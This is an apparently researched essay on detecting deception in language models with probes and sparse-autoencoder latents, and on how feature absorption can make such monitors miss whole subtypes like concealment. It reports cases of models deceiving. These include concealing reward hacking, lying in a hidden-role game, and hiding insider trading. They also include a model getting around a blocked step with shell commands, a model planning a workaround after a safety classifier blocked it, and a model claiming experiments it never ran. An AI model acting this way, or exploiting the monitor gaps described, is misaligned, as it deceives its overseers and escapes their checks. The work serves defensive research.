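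Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains the 0.374 in the Gemma study, but one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples fits that explanation. They had the model play a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The baseline probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. It may have been responding to the model breaking from its role by telling the truth.

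von Klinski and colleagues tested this kind of error more directly in Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true answers from the usual assistant and false ones from 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. A probe trained almost exactly like the Gemma baseline ranked true answers above false ones with an AUC of 0.862. This fell to 0.438 when both answers followed the same character prompt. In a test where the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it, the probe scored 0.170.

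They then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the instructions require a false answer. It scored 0.976 on the characters and 1.000 on the formatting test. Better training data therefore removed most of the failures that might have suggested a separate kind of lie. However, this probe detects statements that contradict what the model normally says, so it would presumably miss most omissions.

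### Deception without an instruction

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B reasons to deceive without telling it to. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory, and reporting that a faulty guard injured a worker would lead to heavy fines. A language model classified each response as honest, a fabrication (inventing something false) or an omission (leaving out the relevant facts). The two kinds of deception come from *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which adds a third, true statements that mislead through framing. Luikham couldn't get the model to produce enough of those spontaneously. For comparison, Luikham also prompted the model explicitly for honesty, fabrication or omission.

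| Probe trained on | Tested on | Honest or deceptive: balanced accuracy | Fabrications identified | Omissions identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | instructed | 0.98 | 100% | 92% |
| Instructed | spontaneous | 0.89 | 16% | 39% |
| Spontaneous | spontaneous | 0.93 | 93% | 77% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive responses. The last two columns come from separate probes that classified the kind of deception. The 0.89 is the best result across several choices of where in the text to train and apply the probe.

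These probes must detect more than an instruction to lie, since a probe trained without such instructions works almost perfectly on responses that follow them. The distinction between honesty and deception also carries over to spontaneous cases much better than the distinction between fabrication and omission. A general deception direction with more variable child directions would produce this pattern.

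Luikham also computed a direction for each setting by subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. The spontaneous and instructed directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. If two directions of equal length share one component and are otherwise at right angles, a cosine of 0.5 means the shared component makes up half of their squared length. Shang and colleagues' averages imply a cosine of about 0.37 between sibling WordNet concepts, so the overlap between Luikham's directions is substantial, although the two spaces aren't directly comparable. Adding the instructed fabrication direction to the activations on spontaneous prompts raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100.

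But the shared component may represent a mismatch with the prompt rather than deception. Every prompt stated the true fact, so an honest response repeated it and a deceptive one contradicted it or left it out. A probe that learned to detect this mismatch would be useless when the prompt didn't state the truth. The cosines also compare the same kind of deception in two settings, so they don't measure how similar fabrication is to omission.

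Results from models trained to deceive are less encouraging. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and deny it, and used the models' written reasoning to verify that they knew about the behaviour. Three detectors that didn't read this reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones. Either the two kinds of lie share little, or the detectors had mostly learned features of the prompts.

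### Clusters of latents

Dictionaries might reveal a family of deception latents without any trained probe. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) looked for such a family in Qwen3-4B. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of one part of a layer from that part's input instead of rebuilding the input. The researchers gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They identified 112 latents that affected whether the model revealed the word, though four entries in the published list are repeats. The ten that appeared most often formed a connected cluster, and suppressing all ten made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously withheld it.

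The cluster seems to be about secrecy. Its labels include "hide / hidden", "data privacy" and "negation", and only two entries in the full list mention deception. The experiment counted any response that withheld the word as deceptive, even though a model that openly refuses to share a password isn't misleading anyone. The connections are also partly a result of the search, which started from words such as "private" and "hidden" and followed links from one latent to the next. The links show influence between latents but don't establish that one concept contains another. At most, the cluster is evidence for a concept of instructed secrecy, which might overlap with a subconcept of deception.

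Concealment that the prompt didn't ask for is closer to what an overseer wants to find. In a forum post, an independent researcher studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it did so. The researcher compared 3,573 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one concealed the objective and the other confessed it. After correction for the number of tests, 43 of 65,536 SAE latents differed significantly between the concealing and confessing responses. The difference disappeared when the analysis covered the whole conversation instead of only the response.

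Some of these latents respond to ordinary phrases. One fires on self-descriptions such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise for the user's question followed by a change of subject. The praise latent still showed half the difference when the original model, which had no training in concealment, read the same responses, so it was partly detecting how the evasive answers were worded. Another latent showed almost no difference in the original model, so training may have added something beyond wording. The post doesn't test whether any of the 43 latents contributes to the concealment or fires on other kinds of deception.

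### Separating a weak family from a wrong cue

Poor transfer between kinds of deception doesn't rule out a general direction. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found that the AUC of a general linear probe in Mistral Small 3.1 24B ranged from 0.84 on one kind of lie to 0.13 on another. Probes trained separately on each dataset, using the model's response to a follow-up question, scored between 0.75 and 1.00. The information was available, but the general probe had the wrong direction for some lies. In their experiments on another model, using SAE latents instead of raw activations made little difference.

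*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports both general and specific directions for truth in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together did well on each of them. After the researchers removed the general directions, new probes could still detect individual kinds but were close to chance on the others.

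A probe can detect every kind of deception in its training data even if those kinds have no concept in common. Suppose three kinds have directions u₁, u₂ and u₃ at right angles to one another. The sum u₁ + u₂ + u₃ has a positive dot product with each direction, so it detects all three kinds. Its dot product with the direction of a fourth, unrelated kind, at right angles to these, is zero. If each kind instead has the direction p + rᵢ, where p is shared and the rᵢ are at right angles to p and to one another, the average of the first three directions has a dot product of ‖p‖² with the fourth. Testing the probe on a kind left out of training can therefore distinguish a real parent concept from a sum of unrelated parts.

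Deception currently seems most likely to be a family of concepts with a weak common part, mainly because Luikham's probes transfer between spontaneous and instructed deception. The 16 probes of Natarajan and colleagues add little support on their own, because their scores would also vary if deception were a single concept and each probe had learned a different wrong cue from its prompt.

An experiment to separate these explanations would need several kinds of spontaneous deception, with honest and deceptive responses to the same prompts. It would also need controls that break the link between deception and other cues, such as true answers given against instructions, role-play that misleads nobody, sincere errors and open refusals to share a secret. Researchers would train a general probe on every kind of deception but one, with the controls labelled as honest, and test it on the kind left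 out. They would then compare its results with those of a probe trained on that kind and tested on new examples of it.

| Structure inside the model | General probe on the missing kind | Advantage of the specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, with earlier probes misled by cues | high AUC | small |
| Family with a weak common part | above chance | large |
| Unrelated kinds | about chance | large |

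Repeating this for every kind of deception would show whether the common part covers all of them or only a few. Collecting the examples is the difficult part, because Luikham's model rarely fabricated anything without being told to.

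## What a monitor built on dictionary features can miss

If deception is a family of concepts with a common part, a dictionary may have a latent for that part. A developer could then monitor for deception by flagging every transcript on which that latent fires strongly. Feature absorption could cause this monitor to miss some deceptive transcripts, but only if five things are true.

1. Deception has several subtypes, such as fabrication and concealment.
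2. At least one of them, say concealment, has its own latent.
3. Training has silenced the "deception" latent on cases of concealment.
4. The monitor uses only the "deception" latent.
5. The developer tested it on examples that include no concealment.

The monitor would then miss every act of concealment, and the test would not reveal this. When Chanin and colleagues first described absorption, they warned that latents may be unreliable for tracking all cases of a behaviour, such as bias or deception.

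### What the gap would cost

Suppose a developer screens transcripts of which 1,000 involve deception, and 200 of those are cases of concealment. The "deception" latent fires on 95 percent of the other 800, or 760, and on none of the 200. Its recall is therefore 0.76, but a test without concealment cases would measure it as 0.95. Including 4 concealment cases in a test of 200 deceptive transcripts would hardly help reveal the gap, because the expected recall would be 0.93, which is within sampling error of 0.95.

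Missing one whole subtype is worse than missing the same number of cases at random. If misses were random, a model that deceives five times would have a 0.24⁵ chance, or less than 0.1 percent, of escaping all five checks. But when absorption makes the monitor miss all concealment, a model that deceives only by concealing escapes every time. Finding no concealment therefore sets no upper limit on how often it occurs. By contrast, if a monitor with a recall of 0.95 for fabrication finds none in a million transcripts, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is about 3 per million.

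The gap could also grow as developers act on what the monitor finds. Suppose a change to the model's training removes 90 percent of the deception the latent can detect but leaves concealment unchanged. The number of true cases flagged falls from 760 to 76, which looks like a tenfold improvement. The actual number of cases falls only from 1,000 to 280, and recall drops from 0.76 to 0.27.

One response is to monitor the narrower latents too. The table assumes that each latent fires on 0.1 percent of honest transcripts and that these false alarms don't overlap.

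| Latents monitored | True cases flagged | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deception" only | 760 | 999 | 0.76 | 43% |
| "Deception" and "concealment" | 950 | 1,998 | 0.95 | 32% |
| "Deception" and four narrower latents, including "concealment" | 950 | 4,995 | 0.95 | 16% |

A developer who knew where the gap was would need to add only one latent. Without that knowledge, the developer would have to add all four, and three of them would produce about 3,000 false alarms without detecting anything new.

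Low precision is less of a problem if a language model reviews the flags before a person does. If that review keeps 95 percent of the true cases and dismisses 95 percent of the false alarms, the five latents yield about 902 true cases and 250 false alarms, a precision of 78 percent. The review cannot recover cases that the single latent never flagged, so it makes sense to flag broadly first and filter afterwards.

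### How likely each condition is

Deception is a broad concept, but language models may not have a general direction for it. Luikham's probes, which transferred between spontaneous and instructed deception, are the best evidence that they do. If they don't, a latent labelled "deception" covers only one or a few kinds of deception and misses the others even without absorption. The monitor would still fail, but searching other latents for the parent direction would not fix it.

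Narrower latents do exist. Templeton and colleagues found separate ones for secrecy and manipulation in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic's dictionary for Claude Mythos Preview has one for "strategic manipulation". *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on that model, adds "avoiding suspicion" and "theft rationalization". It also cites latents numbered above 1.6 million, so the dictionary has room for many narrow concepts, but it warns that such dictionaries may still be too small to capture every relevant feature. Absorption requires a dictionary like this, with room for some of a concept's children but not all. These latents may not strictly be children of deception, however, since people can keep secrets honestly.

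No published study appears to have shown absorption in a deception latent. The existing evidence comes from first letters and families of words. There is no obvious reason deception would be exempt, but absorption adds little sparsity when parent and child rarely occur together, and the text used to train an SAE may contain few examples of a model concealing something. If concealment is sometimes innocent, absorption should also be only partial, though the weakened deception latent could still fall below a monitor's threshold.

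Tests of absorption use single words, but a monitor can also take a latent's highest activation over a whole transcript. If the "deception" latent missed 80 percent of the relevant tokens at random, a transcript with 20 such tokens would go undetected only about 1 percent of the time. The misses probably wouldn't be random, though, because all 20 tokens might belong to the same act of concealment.

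The test set is quite likely to have gaps, partly because of how people choose latents. If a developer picks the latent that best separates a set of labelled examples, and none of those examples involve concealment, the selection does not favour a latent that covers concealment. Testing on more examples from the same source would not expose the problem. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes generalisation to new kinds of data as under-explored and calls for much larger and more diverse datasets.

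### Deception latents that stayed silent

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a field test. It adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. The model receives a transcript of five rounds in which it is the hidden leader, and the other players then ask which side it is on. The prompt instructs the model to play ruthlessly to win. Lying is against the rules of the game, but the newly elected president can pardon a lie. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

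The researchers then checked five latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents, which a language model had labeled. The four labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. They were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier study in which an AI stock trader hid its use of inside information from its managers. Only the fifth, a latent for secrecy, fired reliably.

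Absorption would make broad latents stay silent while a narrower one fires, but DeLeeuw and colleagues did not test for it. They suspect that the labels are wrong, or that the model's strategic deception is spread over many latents. The evidence is also thin. The paper gives no firing rates for the five latents and no comparison with honest answers. Its appendix describes two of the four silent latents as "consistently flagged". This is hard to reconcile with the main result, though the phrase may refer to the keyword search that found them.

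Further tests could separate the possible explanations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The latents respond to text about deception | They fire on news reports of fraud but not on the model's own lies of any kind |
| The model treats the lie as a move in a game | A probe trained on other lies also fails on the game |
| The dictionary has no general deception latent | A probe finds a general direction that no single latent matches |
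| The secrecy latent has absorbed the general direction | A "deception" latent fires on the model's other lies, and in the game the secrecy latent adds to the reconstruction along that latent's direction |

Misleading labels seem the most likely explanation. "Misinformation in news contexts" and "falsehoods in political speech" sound like descriptions of articles about dishonesty, so there is no reason to expect these latents to fire when a model lies about being a liberal. To establish absorption, researchers would also have to repeat Chanin and colleagues' check for the word "short", by removing the deception direction from the secrecy latent and seeing whether the latent's effect on the model's answer disappears.

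### Latents compared with probes

A linear probe can also be trained on the dictionary latents' activations instead of the model's original activations. Moustafa and colleagues compared the two inputs on Gemma-2-27B, at a layer about two thirds of the way through, using every category of lie in the DolusChat dataset. On most test sets, probes on SAE latents did about as well as probes on the original activations, or slightly worse. The main exception was a setting that put the model under pressure to do harm, where using the latents improved some scores. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the latents helped separate deception from other safety-related signals in that setting.

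Results from a probe trained on the whole dictionary are weak evidence about a monitor that uses one latent, because the probe can combine a broad latent with its children. If the training data includes concealment, the probe can give weight to the "concealment" latent and detect cases that the broad latent misses.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a larger difference in 2025, when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of requests not in the training data. The best single latent could not fit even the training examples well. Probes limited to about 20 latents handled familiar kinds of requests but did clearly worse on new kinds. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also generalised worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests the dictionary had lost relevant information. In the same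 year, Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

Absorption could explain some of the trouble with new kinds of input. Let d_A be the direction for deception and d_B what concealment adds to it, with the two at right angles and of length one. Suppose the training data include deception but no concealment. A probe on the original activations can learn d_A, and an act of concealment then scores

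d_A · (d_A + d_B) = 1

which is the same as any other deception. A sparse probe trained on the latents gives weight to the "deception" latent but none to the "concealment" latent, which never fired in training. Under full absorption, its score for concealment is zero. However, the team did not test whether absorption caused its results, and the information lost in reconstruction would hurt sparse probes too.

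### How Anthropic has used latents

The most detailed public account of monitoring with latents is in the April 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An automated process built pairs of contrasting examples for concepts including deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested, then used the pairs to find matching latents. The team added other latents it had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

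During the model's later training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and recorded each latent's highest activation. It flagged a transcript if this value exceeded the 99th percentile for a separate calibration set. Claude then clustered the flagged transcripts. The team discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

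In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for information on how its work would be graded, and the "strategic manipulation" latent fired. In another, the model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened an application finder and ran shell commands from there. Latents for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security fired as it did this.

This design avoids the weakest version of the monitor because it checks many latents, but it also produces many false alarms. If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each latent flags about 1 percent of them, so if only one transcript in a thousand is a true case, a latent's precision could not exceed 10 percent. The clustering makes the resulting workload manageable. However, a percentile threshold does not protect against soft absorption, because a latent that activates more weakly on one subtype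 may stay below a cutoff set by the other subtypes.

Anthropic presents the flagged transcripts as case studies and gives no recall figure for the method. It never used the latents' activations as a direct training signal, but it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed. Such fixes are a sensible use of a monitor, but they could also increase an undetected subtype's share of the remaining cases.

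Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a different tool in its section on model internals, a natural language autoencoder that turns an activation into a written description. A Claude-based investigator uses these descriptions to look for differences between what the model represents and what it writes. In one session, the model told a user that its new strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it had run nothing. The autoencoder described the model at that point as inventing an experiment. In other cases, the model left out a caveat that it represented as important, which is close to deception by omission.

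Written descriptions don't depend on a fixed list of latents, so absorption is not an obvious problem for them. But in the April card, Anthropic warned that an earlier tool of this kind could make up details. The investigator also worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Used this way, it can explain suspicious behaviour but cannot find deception in transcripts that looked normal.

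### Closing the gap

The easiest remedy is to test each subtype separately. If a latent's recall on concealment is 0.95, the chance that it fires on five or fewer of ten cases is less than 1 in 10,000, so ten good examples are enough to reveal absorption of all the cases, or even half of them. Developers should report the lowest recall for any subtype alongside the average. The 16 kinds of deception that Natarajan and colleagues took from a human taxonomy would be a reasonable start, though no list can include kinds that nobody has identified.

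A monitor could check a whole family of latents at once if the children were grouped under their parent, but someone has to find the children first. Searching for latents that fire together fails under full absorption, so decoder columns are a better guide. In the toy case, the absorbing latent's column is (d_A + d_B)/√2, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent's. Real cases are harder to identify, as the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S". That is nearly six times the typical size for random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, but latents can overlap that much for other reasons, so each candidate would need its own test.

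Hierarchical dictionaries aim to prevent absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one. Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption in Gemma but not in GPT-2 small. In a gated design, child latents cannot fire when their parent is inactive. Nobody seems to have tested either design on deception latents.

Another option is to look at what all the latents contribute together along the parent direction. If p is that direction, with length one, the score is

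p · (x̂ − b_dec) = f₁(p · d₁) + f₂(p · d₂) + f₃(p · d₃) + …

where each f is a latent's activation and each d its decoder column. The table applies this to an input with both concepts at a strength of 1, using the values from the earlier toy experiments for soft absorption.

| Absorption | "Deception" latent's activation | "Concealment" latent's activation | Contribution of "deception" along p | Contribution of "concealment" along p | Score |
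|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Soft | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Full | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score is the same in every row because absorption moves the parent's direction to another latent without removing it from the reconstruction. This can happen in a real model, as when the "short" latent supplies the missing "starts with S" direction.

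This method is effectively a linear probe. The dot product of p with the reconstruction differs from its dot product with the original activation only by the part of the reconstruction error that lies along p. One might as well use the original activation and avoid that error, especially since Google DeepMind found that probes on reconstructions generalised worse.

The dictionary can still supply the direction p. In the toy case, the parent latent's decoder column stays correct even when its encoder has developed exceptions, so a developer could use the "deception" latent's decoder column as a probe without labelled examples. That probe would detect the concealment that the latent misses.

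A probe that uses a deception latent's direction needs a threshold, which is hard to set without labelled examples. Suppose 50 unrelated latents are active on a token, each with a strength of 1 and a random direction in 2,304 dimensions. Together they add noise to the probe's score with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A threshold of 0.5 would then give a false alarm on about 1 token in 3,000, so more than a quarter of 1,000-token transcripts would have at least one. Related concepts such as crime would overlap with deception more than random directions do. Training on labelled examples can adjust the probe to reduce interference from common sources like these, and the examples also provide a check on whether the latent's label was right.

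A separate monitor that reads the model's text would add some protection, and *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* recommends using both kinds of monitor. If a text monitor caught half of the deception that the latent misses, overall recall would rise from 0.76 to 0.88. But a text monitor can't catch deception that leaves no trace in the text.

### Steering and removing a concept

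Developers may want to suppress deception as well as detect it. Absorption interferes with suppression too, because switching off a latent that is already inactive changes nothing. For an act of concealment, the activation is d_A + d_B. The table shows what remains after three possible interventions when absorption is complete.

| Intervention | What remains |
|---|---|
| Switch off the "deception" latent | d_A + d_B |
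| Switch off the "concealment" latent | neither direction |
| Subtract the activation's component along d_A | d_B |

Switching off the narrow latent removes the general concept along with everything specific to concealment, so it may have side effects. Subtracting the component along d_A works in every case and, like the linear probe, doesn't require the dictionary once the direction is known. Under soft absorption, switching off the broad latent removes only part of the concept. With the toy values above, 78 percent would remain.

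Adding a concept should be easier, since the broad latent's decoder column still points in the right direction. But increasing the "concealment" latent would also add general deception, and a researcher could wrongly attribute the effect to concealment alone.

DeLeeuw and colleagues tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with a different dictionary and more than 100 latents related to deception, identity and scheming. In a version of the game with snails and slugs, the model kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, even with individual deception latents fully suppressed. Suppressing latents for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Turning up a latent for people falling for trickery made the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest.

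Absorption would explain why adding a concept works but suppressing it fails, but so would anything else that keeps a latent inactive. The addition also succeeded with only one latent out of more than 100. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented lying, but it also made the model's answers much less coherent, so general damage to the model may be a better explanation than the removal of a shared concept.

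Removing every latent for rule-breaking could remove a safeguard. Anthropic found that these latents sometimes encouraged an action and sometimes discouraged it. They apparently discouraged it by making the violation more salient, which led the model to be cautious.

### Discovery and detection

Barez and colleagues advise that SAEs are better suited to exploration than to detecting a known concept. Missed instances matter less in exploration because a single transcript can reveal a behaviour nobody was looking for.

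Absorption is less harmful when a person looks at all the active latents, because they can notice the "concealment" latent firing even when the "deception" latent does not. In one of Anthropic's examples, a safety classifier had blocked Claude Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model planned a workaround that left a place for the user to add the flag later. Anthropic reports that latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired while the model wrote the plan, although the text mentioned none of these things. A monitor that used only a general "deception" latent might have missed this.

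Exploration can also turn up latents that track something other than deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. The two groups formed visible clusters, but the top latents had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". These latents may only indicate that the model placed a trade, which is already clear from the text, and not that it lied about the trade.

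The two uses are also harder to separate in practice than the reply suggests. A developer who discovers a "deception" latent may use it to collect examples and then train a probe on them. If absorption keeps the latent from firing on concealment, those examples will contain no concealment, and the probe can detect it only through a direction that the subtypes share. Suppose the examples cover three equally common subtypes, and that each subtype, including concealment, combines the shared direction with one of its own, where all these directions are equally long and at right angles to each other. A probe along the average direction of the examples would then score concealment three quarters as high as the subtypes it was trained on. If the subtypes share no direction, the probe will miss concealment just as the latent does.
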